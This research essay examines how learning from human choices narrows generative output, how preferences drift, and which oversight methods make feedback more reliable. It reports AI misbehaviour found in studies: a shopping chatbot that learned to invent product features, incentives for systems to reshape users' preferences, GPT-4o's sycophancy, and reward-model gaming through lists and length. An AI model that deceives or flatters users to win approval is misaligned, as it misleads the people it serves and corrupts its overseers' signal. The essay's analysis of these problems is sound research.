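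## Does repeated choice narrow the output and change the chooser?

A product can win more approval while its outputs become more alike, and a test that counts thumbs-up clicks would measure only the approval. Training can turn a slight preference for one kind of output into a large majority of outputs, which reduces variety. An early accident can give one kind of output a lead that grows until it crowds out the rest (lock-in). People can also come to like whatever they keep seeing (preference drift). These effects can all occur even when every click is sincere, but they have different causes and remedies.

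### Slight preferences and large majorities

Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of photographs and woodcuts of the poppy-field cat, and people prefer photographs by a reward gap of 0.2. Shown one of each, they pick the photograph 55% of the time. RLHF with a KL weight of 0.1 raises the share of photographs to 88%, as do ten rounds of curation with very many variants. Woodcuts then make up 12% of the output, even though people chose them 45% of the time.

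*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) looked for this loss in language models with 7 billion weights, comparing models that had only learned to imitate good answers with models that had also gone through RLHF. The RLHF models gave less varied outputs on a range of measures. They also performed better on inputs unlike their training data, which gave developers a reason to accept the loss of variety.

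### A liking for familiar text

Variety can shrink even among outputs that people consider equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (October 2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to the raters, who tend to favour text that feels familiar. A language model already gives such text a high probability, so the paper writes the reward as

reward = merit + a × ln(original chance),

where a measures how strongly raters favour the familiar. With this reward, the best generator under RLHF's objective is

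new chance of x = (original chance of x)^(1 + a/β) × e^(merit/β) / Z.

Suppose people find four jokes equally funny, and the jokes have original chances of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. The most common joke's share rises to 72% if a equals β, and to 93% if a is three times β.

The paper's remedy is to change the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of just one joke. The model still gives the most typical answer, but the most typical answer to this request is a varied list rather than a single stock joke. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as the ordinary prompt and recovered about two-thirds of the variety the model had before preference training. Preference training had evidently not removed the less typical jokes from the model. But the prompt only helps people using a finished model. If they click the most familiar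 of the five jokes and a developer trains on those clicks, the next version will favour familiar jokes again.

### When taste follows the output

In these calculations the generator changes but people's tastes stay fixed. Wei and colleagues let both change. Their update for the generator mixes the curated outputs with reference data:

new chance of x = (reference share × chance of x in the reference data) + (curated share × old chance of x × selection factor of x).

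The two shares add up to 1. The update for the person is

new taste = (1 − b) × old taste + b × (average features of the generator's new outputs).

The number b is the rate at which taste adapts. When b is 0.1, a person's taste moves a tenth of the way toward the current output in each round, and their next choices depend on the new taste.

Under these two rules, chance can determine which option wins. Suppose a person likes photographs and woodcuts equally, and the generator happens to make 60% photographs. Suppose also that there is no reference data, b is 0.1, the person sees very many variants, and the sharpness of their choices is 5.

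| Round | Photographs in the output | Photographs' lead in the person's taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 93% | 0.24 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.38 |

If taste stayed fixed, the output would remain at 60% photographs, because the person has no preference. When taste drifts, seeing more photographs makes the person slightly prefer them, and the resulting choices make photographs even more common. If the generator had started with 60% woodcuts, woodcuts would have taken over just as fast. Photographs take over even from a 51% share, though they then need 11 rounds to pass 90%.

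Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the generator can settle permanently on any single output if no other output has the same features. The generator then makes nothing else, and the person's taste matches that output exactly. If two outputs have the same features, a mixture of them can last, because the person's choices don't distinguish between them.

The proof covers only the last stage of the takeover. When outputs share no features, it applies only once one output makes up more than seven-eighths of the total and the person's taste is close to it. It doesn't establish how often a small early lead grows that far. Such a lead does grow that far in the example, but only because the person began with no preference.

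### What reference data changes

Reference data sets a minimum share for each kind of output it includes. If a fifth of every training batch is reference data, and a tenth of that is woodcuts, then at least 2% of each batch is woodcuts, whatever people click. If the generator learned perfectly from these batches, at least 2% of its output would be woodcuts too.

With enough reference data, the starting point also stops mattering. The next table shows the long-run share of photographs in the same example, with reference data that is half photographs and half woodcuts.

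| Share of reference data | Photographs start at 60% | Photographs start at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |

At 50%, woodcuts survive, but the early accident still determines which kind is in the majority. Above about 71%, the generator reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point.

Wei and colleagues prove in general that a single stable outcome exists, but under a condition far stricter than this example needs. The curated share would have to be less than one part in ten billion at a sharpness of 5, or under 0.3% at a sharpness of 1. They describe the constants behind the condition as worst-case values and expect larger shares to work in practice.

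If tastes stay fixed, less reference data is enough. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove that there is a single stable outcome when the reference share exceeds (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of variants in each choice. The threshold is 50% for pairs and 75% for sets of four, and it approaches 100% as K grows. With unlimited variants, however, their proof requires only a nonzero amount of reference data that includes some of the highest-reward outputs. The high thresholds for finite sets may therefore reflect the method of proof. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens below these thresholds.

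They also show that, without reference data, a tiny change in rewards can change the final output completely. Photographs and woodcuts both last if their rewards are equal, but if photographs gain an advantage of 0.01, they eventually replace the woodcuts. With enough reference data, a small change in rewards makes only a small change in the output.

### Aeroplanes, cats and sports news

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on the same ten classes of small pictures that Ferbach and colleagues had used. In each round, an image generator made 10,000 pictures, a simulated chooser kept 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further on the kept pictures. They then moved the chooser's taste 1% of the way toward the new output.

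When the chooser started out favouring only aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it started out favouring only cats, cats came to dominate. In another pair of runs, 90% of each batch was real pictures spread evenly over the ten classes, and the classes stayed close to equal whichever preference the chooser started with. When half of each batch was real, aeroplanes levelled off at about 50%.

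These runs show collapse and the effect of reference data, but they don't show chance determining which class took over, because the chooser preferred aeroplanes from the start. Drift didn't cause the collapse either. At 1% drift per round, the chooser's taste keeps over 80% of its original makeup after 20 rounds, and raising the rate to 30% slowed the takeover. Drift moves the chooser's taste toward whatever the output contains, so it weakened the preference for aeroplanes while the output still included all ten classes and strengthened it again only as aeroplanes became common.

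The main results come from a single run per setting. Wei and colleagues repeated one setting three times with a second type of image generator, and the share of aeroplanes after ten rounds was between 58.3% and 59.0% each time. Luck therefore made little difference in that setting, but all three runs began with the same taste, so they can't show how a different chance event early on would affect the result.

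The trained generator also moved much more slowly than the equations predict. With a sharpness of 5 and very many variants, aeroplanes should have reached about 94% after one round. With a sharpness of 1, they should have reached that level after five rounds, but in the experiment the classes stayed close to balanced. The second generator's pictures also became blurrier from round to round, which the theory doesn't account for.

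A test with the smallest version of GPT-2 gave a similar but rougher result. The simulated reader wanted only sports news, and sports made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. But the shares of the four news topics fluctuated, and they were uneven even when the researchers trained the model only on real articles split equally among the topics.

Wei and colleagues also chose reference data to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output, despite choices that favoured aeroplanes. When half of each batch was drawn evenly from real pictures, the four classes ended at between 5.9% and 7.7%. They ended at between 8.4% and 11.3% when only a third of each batch was real but nearly all of that third showed the protected classes. Reference data of this kind protects only the classes people choose to include, and the second mixture contained no real birds, cats,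 deer or dogs.

### Do people's tastes move?

The drift rule is an assumption, since no people took part in these experiments. Wei and colleagues support it by citing research showing that AI tools change what people write and think. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that help from a language model systematically alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that story ideas from an AI model made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another.

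The study most relevant to drift is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues. They asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those people's texts leaned toward that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

A shift in opinion after one writing session does not establish a lasting change in taste over many rounds of choosing. The findings on writing style are weaker evidence of such a change, because someone can accept a model's wording without coming to prefer it. None of this research measures b, the rate that the speed of lock-in depends on.

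People's tastes may also drift away from the output. Someone who has seen a hundred soft daylight photographs may start to want something different. Wei and colleagues discuss two alternative rules, one that limits how far taste can move at once and one that varies how fast it moves, but both pull taste toward the output. A rule that included boredom would work against lock-in and might make people's tastes move in cycles.

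### Which taste should count?

If tastes do change, it becomes unclear what serving a person's preferences means. In the example with 60% photographs, the person starts with a taste of 0.5 for each kind, so every picture has a reward of 0.5. Once the generator makes only photographs and the person's taste has shifted to match, each picture has a reward of 1. The generator is then twice as good by the person's present taste but no better by their original taste, and they have lost the woodcuts.

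*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing people, since a person who has come to want less demanding things is easier to satisfy. The paper compares eight possible goals, including serving the preferences a person starts with and serving the ones they end up with. Each goal either gives the system an incentive to influence people in ways they wouldn't want or makes it too cautious to be of much use.

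People often value having changed, so counting only their starting taste is less safe than it looks. Someone who learns to enjoy woodcuts by seeing many of them might be glad of it, but a generator tied to their first ten clicks would never have shown them enough. Clicks can't settle which taste to count, because a click made after the change expresses the new taste whether or not the person would have agreed to acquire it.

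### People who disagree

In Zhao and colleagues' model, a generator trained without reference data narrows to the outputs with the highest average utility, even when the people choosing have different tastes. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that several kinds of output can last if selection alternates between different reward functions.

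The two papers model disagreement differently. Zhao and colleagues vary taste randomly and independently for each picture on the screen, as though a different person scored each one, and the differences average out before anyone chooses. Falahati and colleagues pick one reward function at random for each set, as though one person judged the whole screen, which is closer to how people use an image generator.

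Suppose 60% of people prefer photographs to woodcuts by 3 units of utility, the other 40% prefer woodcuts by the same amount, and everyone sees very many variants. If a different person scores each picture, photographs have the higher average utility and eventually take over. If one person judges each screen, the output settles at 61% photographs and 39% woodcuts. As woodcuts become rare, the people who like them choose only from the few that remain, so each woodcut is more likely to win.

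This protection depends on strong preferences. With a gap of 1 instead of 3, the same crowd ends up with 72% photographs. With an 80% majority and the same gap of 1, woodcuts disappear. In general, the minority's favourite survives only if the majority's share of the crowd is smaller than the chance that a majority member picks their own favourite from a pair. That chance is 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3.

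Falahati and colleagues tested alternating reward functions, each favouring one class, on the ten-class pictures. They measured variety by *entropy*, which is 0 when every picture belongs to one class and 2.30 when all ten classes are equally common. The last column shows how many equally common classes would give the same entropy.

| Preferences taking turns | Entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
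|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Two, used 70% and 30% of the time | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Two, used 60% and 40% of the time | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Two, used equally | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Five, used equally | 1.69 | 5.4 |

Balanced preferences kept much more variety, and the pictures scored better on a standard measure of quality. But a preference that determined 30% of the choices had almost no lasting effect. If the rewards were as strong as in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, which this one copied, the theory predicts that the class it favored would make up about 30% of the output. Real minorities may therefore need more protection than the equations suggest.

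The favourites also have to be far enough apart. In a simulation with two favourite points on a plane, the generator kept both when they were well separated but collapsed to a compromise between them when they were close. Similarly, in a test with GPT-2, text lengths remained more varied the further apart the two preferred lengths were.

### Manipulated choices and other generators

The mechanism that preserves a minority's taste also helps people who click in bad faith. Suppose 90% of people choose honestly and prefer photographs by a gap of 1, while the other 10% pick a woodcut whenever they see one in order to spoil the generator. With very many variants, the output settles at 16% woodcuts, more than the 10% share of bad-faith clickers, because honest people sometimes click woodcuts too. A developer who sees only the clicks can't tell whether someone is trying to spoil the generator or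 just loves woodcuts. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* found that manipulated choices can pull a generator systematically away from what its users want, and that real data makes it more robust.

Sincere choices can also do harm when generators learn from one another's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained one image generator for simulated users who liked warm colours and another for simulated users who liked cool colours. Each generator's training data was half real and half curated, and some of the curated pictures came from the other generator.

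The researchers then added 2,000 curated pictures to the warm generator's data, raising the curated share from 50% to 60%. When no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, this made it better at producing what its own users liked. In a setting where more came from the cool generator, the same addition made it worse, because many of the added pictures reflected the taste of the cool generator's users and trained it toward the colours they preferred.

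Zhang and colleagues also argue that curation can backfire even when the curated data point in the right direction, because the second model reacts to the change and its outputs feed back into the first. Their worked example is weak. Under their update rule, one component of the two models grows about 1.6-fold every cycle, so the pair would never settle at the outcome they calculate. A larger simulation gives better support. In it, increasing the curation of one model lowered the other's alignment, even though the initial push was in a helpful direction.

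Disagreement has opposite effects in the two 2026 papers. The output can keep something for each group when people with different tastes take turns choosing for one generator, but each group can get less of what it likes when the groups have separate generators that train on each other's pictures. A developer who wants to preserve variety would need to know whose choices the training data record, and pictures collected from the web rarely include that information.

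### From small models to products

The experiments on curated retraining used small generators, a few easily named classes and simulated choosers. A classifier that counts aeroplanes can't detect whether the aeroplanes have started to look alike, so the experiments could miss some of the narrowing that users would notice.

In other respects, the simulations probably exaggerate the narrowing. At a sharpness of 5, the simulated chooser almost always picks an aeroplane over another picture. Real choices are much less consistent, as Peng and colleagues found with phone screens. When Wei and colleagues lowered the sharpness to 2.5, the output narrowed more slowly, and at 1 the classes stayed close to balanced. The results are better evidence that the output narrows than of how fast it does, and they give no reliable estimate of how much reference data a commercial generator needs.

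The time 20 rounds take also differs greatly between products. An image generator that learns from ratings only when a new version comes out could take many years, and its developers would also change the data and the training method in that time. Cursor's Tab model takes less than two days. But programmers also write their own code and delete suggestions that don't work, which limits how far approval alone can make the model drift.

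Most developers also have some equivalent of reference data. They train on text and pictures from many sources, and the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the generator near its starting point. In Wei and colleagues' model, the reference data come from outside the loop and never change. New web material is less independent of the loop, because it includes the outputs of earlier generators and the work of people who write with them. If that work has already moved toward the generators' style, adding more of it will stabilise the loop around a taste that has already drifted.

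## Which changes to the loop make choice a better guide?

Reference data and alternating rewards can stop a generator from narrowing, but they don't help anyone notice that a confidently worded answer is wrong. Developers can also change what people know when they click, the timing of the click, how a program turns the click into a reward, and how strongly they optimize the generator for that reward.

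### Helping people find the faults

People with three minutes to judge a long text will miss errors, but a language model can point some out first. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. They were also 50% more likely to find flaws that other people had planted in summaries to mislead readers. But even the larger models seemed to detect some bad answers without being able to describe what was wrong with them.

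OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bugs, they could tell which critiques caught them. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, although the human reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

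The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. The critic also sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, but more than people without help. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a generator on the assisted judgements, so they could only assume that catching more bugs would lead to better code.

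Later work suggests that the form of the help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the verdicts made them less accurate.

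Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found smaller benefits on a wider range of tasks. On questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, people answered 28.4% correctly alone and 38.3% after seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations. The model alone scored 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but did not improve significantly when it was wrong. The help mostly let people adopt correct suggestions, but their clicks can correct a generator only if they notice its mistakes.

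People can also judge a critique of a critique. In one mathematics test in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), human accuracy rose from 53.12% to 56.25% with this extra step. If each figure is based on 128 judgements, as the percentages suggest, the gain is only four more correct judgements.

In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that OpenAI now uses AI review on all its internal code changes and that 80% of developers' reactions are positive. That figure is another approval rate, and it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely too much on the AI reviewer.

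### Clicks that carry a reason

In the earlier example, someone chose a dark, detailed cat over a bright, plain one, and the reward model changed both the brightness and detail weights by 0.5. If the person could also press a button marked "detail", the reward model would change only the detail weight.

For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected feedback of this kind on 18,000 images. Three people judged each image. They marked implausible regions, such as a hand with six fingers, and regions that didn't match the prompt. They also marked the prompt words that were missing or misrepresented in the image, and scored the image for plausibility, match with the prompt, beauty and overall quality. The researchers then trained a model to predict all these judgements.

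To test the plausibility predictions, researchers generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts with Muse, an image generator from Google. For each prompt, they kept the image with the highest predicted score if that score was high enough, then trained Muse on the kept images. Six people compared the new version with the original on 100 new prompts and judged the new version's images more plausible in about 52% of comparisons and less plausible in about 17%.

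This training used only the plausibility scores, so it doesn't show that the marked regions or words helped. The researchers also used the marked regions to repaint faulty parts of images, but they give only examples of the results. Marks work badly for missing objects, because it isn't clear where on a picture to mark a missing cat. The model found only about a third of the words people had marked.

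*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends splitting judgements into separate dimensions and handling each according to why the person's opinion counts. A user's click is evidence about whether the words on a poster are spelled correctly, and it can be overruled by checking a dictionary. But if the question is whether the user likes the colours, their answer should be final. The reasons users select for their choices can also mislead, since people may press "colour" because it is the closest button to a feeling they can't explain.

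### Judging after the outcome

Someone planning a trip would rate an itinerary more accurately after finding that a museum on it was closed. But waiting for such outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice just to collect ratings would be unethical. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) instead simulate the outcome before asking for a rating.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. Buying a product that doesn't meet the need has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. For a suitable product, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough gives a utility of 0.8.

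The researchers used a language model to play the shoppers and simulate the outcomes. When they trained a chatbot with 7 billion weights on ratings given before the outcome, the ratings rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on ratings given after the outcome led to lower ratings (0.41) but higher utility (0.18). Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes.

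They then tested two versions of another chatbot on 200 people. The participants rated the advice, then learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement.

| Result with real people | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
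| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked almost equally good until people learned the outcome, so a test based on immediate ratings would have missed the difference.

The method works because the simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. A false claim about resolution can persuade the shopper to buy, but it doesn't change the simulated television's resolution. The chatbot could still learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates. The shopping task's outcome is also easy to check. It would be much harder to predict by simulation whether a cereal café will survive its first year or whether an apology will save a friendship.

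Waiting longer before asking for a rating helps, with diminishing returns. If each later step matters 90% as much as the one before, a rating that covers the first ten steps after the advice can still miss 31% of what matters, and one that covers the first thirty can miss 4%.

### Reward models that disagree

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same output. Suppose five models score one cat 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and another 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The second cat has the higher average, 2.4 against 2.0. But if the program penalizes disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation from the average, the first cat scores 1.86 and the second only 0.55.

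*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models on summaries and chatbot answers. Reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar outputs often made different choices among new ones. Two models with separate initial training picked different winners from the same 16 outputs more than half the time.

Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the generator's ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of reward models that shared their initial training and 90% for an ensemble trained separately from the start. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the other models' errors, but a separate language model also favoured the ensembles. Subtracting the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores from their average made little difference to the results.

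The ensembles failed when all their reward models made the same mistake. After training, about half the chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the original data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the aim was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move a generator to outputs so unlike the original data that every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. For example, five reward models that all favor detail could all give a high score to a cat with an unreadable tangle of whiskers.

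Newer work mostly makes ensembles need less computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some ensembles whose reward models share most of their weights, and others that average the weights of several models into one. Sharing so many weights probably also makes the models' errors more alike, since the most useful ensemble in the earlier tests was the one whose models had the least in common.

Developers can correct for a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests comparing answers of the same length and collecting separate labels for style. Developers can also use the method behind Arena's style control, giving length its own weight in the reward model and leaving that weight out when the model ranks answers. Suppose a 300-word answer scores 0.5 for content, a 100-word answer scores 0.8, and each hundred words adds 0.3. The long answer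 wins 1.4 to 1.1 with the length bonus and loses 0.8 to 0.5 without it.

Like Arena's correction, this one can remove some quality along with the style. It also misses any feature that didn't affect the original choices. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a correction fitted to those choices would have removed almost nothing.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

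A KL limit restrains training whatever errors the reward model makes, but it also restrains improvement. Suppose value and appearance error follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example. If training raises the reward as far as a limit of D nats allows, value and appearance error each rise by the square root of D. Tightening the limit from 4 nats to 1 therefore halves both the gain in value and the rise in appearance error, from 2 to 1.

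How far training can raise an output's share under the limit also depends on how common the output already is, not on how useful it is. Suppose half of a chat assistant's answers about a medicine open with praise for the question, and one in a hundred warns about a dangerous dose. With a limit of 0.7 nats, training could make every answer open with praise, but could raise the share that includes the warning to only about 28%.

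Early stopping has the same weakness, but stopping slightly too soon loses little of the gain. On the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, stopping at a quarter of the KL divergence at which true reward peaks gives 75% of the maximum gain with best-of-K and 85% with reinforcement learning. Finding the peak requires a separate measure of quality, because the reward model's own score doesn't show where it is.

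### Clicks as a monitor

Developers can also keep clicks out of training and use them only to watch for problems. If OpenAI had kept thumbs ratings out of GPT-4o's training, its staff could more easily have recognised a sudden rise in approval during testing as a reason to investigate. Staff can also use clusters of thumbs-down clicks to find conversations that went wrong. They would still need to read a random sample of conversations, because users who enjoy being flattered don't complain.

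Using clicks to monitor a model rather than train it considerably reduces the pressure to win approval, but doesn't remove it if developers release whichever version gets the most thumbs-up. Choosing one of eight versions carries at most 3 bits of information per release, whereas training can draw on millions of clicks. OpenAI later promised to block a release for sycophancy even when users like the new version, which reduces the pressure further.

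The drawback of using clicks only to monitor a system, not to train it, is that developers give up useful information. Cursor's Tab model learned to interrupt programmers less often by training on their keypresses, which would be hard to achieve with written rules. People's choices may be the only record of some tastes in pictures. Using clicks only for monitoring therefore makes most sense for advice, which can please and harm people at the same time, and least sense for the look of a picture, where the user is the best judge.

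### A small image tool for one user

Suppose someone wants a tool that learns which pictures of cats in poppy fields they would like on posters. The following design draws on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

The generator's weights stay fixed because one person's clicks are too few to retrain it safely. The user can delete a bad taste profile at any time. Each screen shows four variants of the same prompt, and a session has 15 screens, which is about as many as people tolerate. In the first session, the variants differ widely in a few named features, such as brightness, detail and range of colours.

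From the second session on, the program generates 100 pictures for each screen. It scores them with several small reward models and shows four: the two with the highest average score, the one whose scores vary most between models, and one chosen at random. The models should use different features so that they are less likely to share an error. The random picture gives the user a chance to choose something the models wrongly score low. Searching more than 100 pictures would increase the risk of finding ones that score high only because of errors in the models. A user who wants something as rare as a woodcut would do better to type the word.

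After each pick, the user can press "colour", "detail", "style" or "fault", or skip the question. If they press "fault" to mark a malformed paw on a rejected picture, the program does not change its estimate of their taste.

Three screens in each session repeat earlier ones with the pictures in a different order. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing very inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A tool with one user can't remove anyone, but it can learn less from each click if that user is inconsistent. Over four sessions, someone clicking at random would make the same choice on about three of the 12 repeats. Someone who always preferred one picture to the other three by a reward gap of 3 would do so on about nine. With a gap of 1, they would do so on only about four, which is hard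 to tell from chance.

After each session, the program ranks the same reserve set of 100 pictures. It stops asking for choices when at least eight of the top ten are unchanged from the previous session, or after four sessions at most. A stable ranking means that more clicks would change little, but it may still not match the user's taste.

To check that, the user returns at least a day later and compares 20 pairs of pictures. Each pair has one picture the tool chose and one random picture from the same generator. The pictures appear at poster size and without labels, and the tool never trains on the answers. A month later, the user can also report which posters are still on the wall.

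If the user had no real preference, the tool's pictures would win 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time, so 15 wins is a reasonable pass mark. A tool whose pictures really win 80% of the time would pass about four checks in five, but one whose pictures win 60% of the time would pass only about one in eight. The user couldn't tell from 12 wins out of 20 whether the tool had learned anything. Detecting a 60% win rate reliably would take about 200 comparisons, more than three times as many choices as the user made to train the tool.
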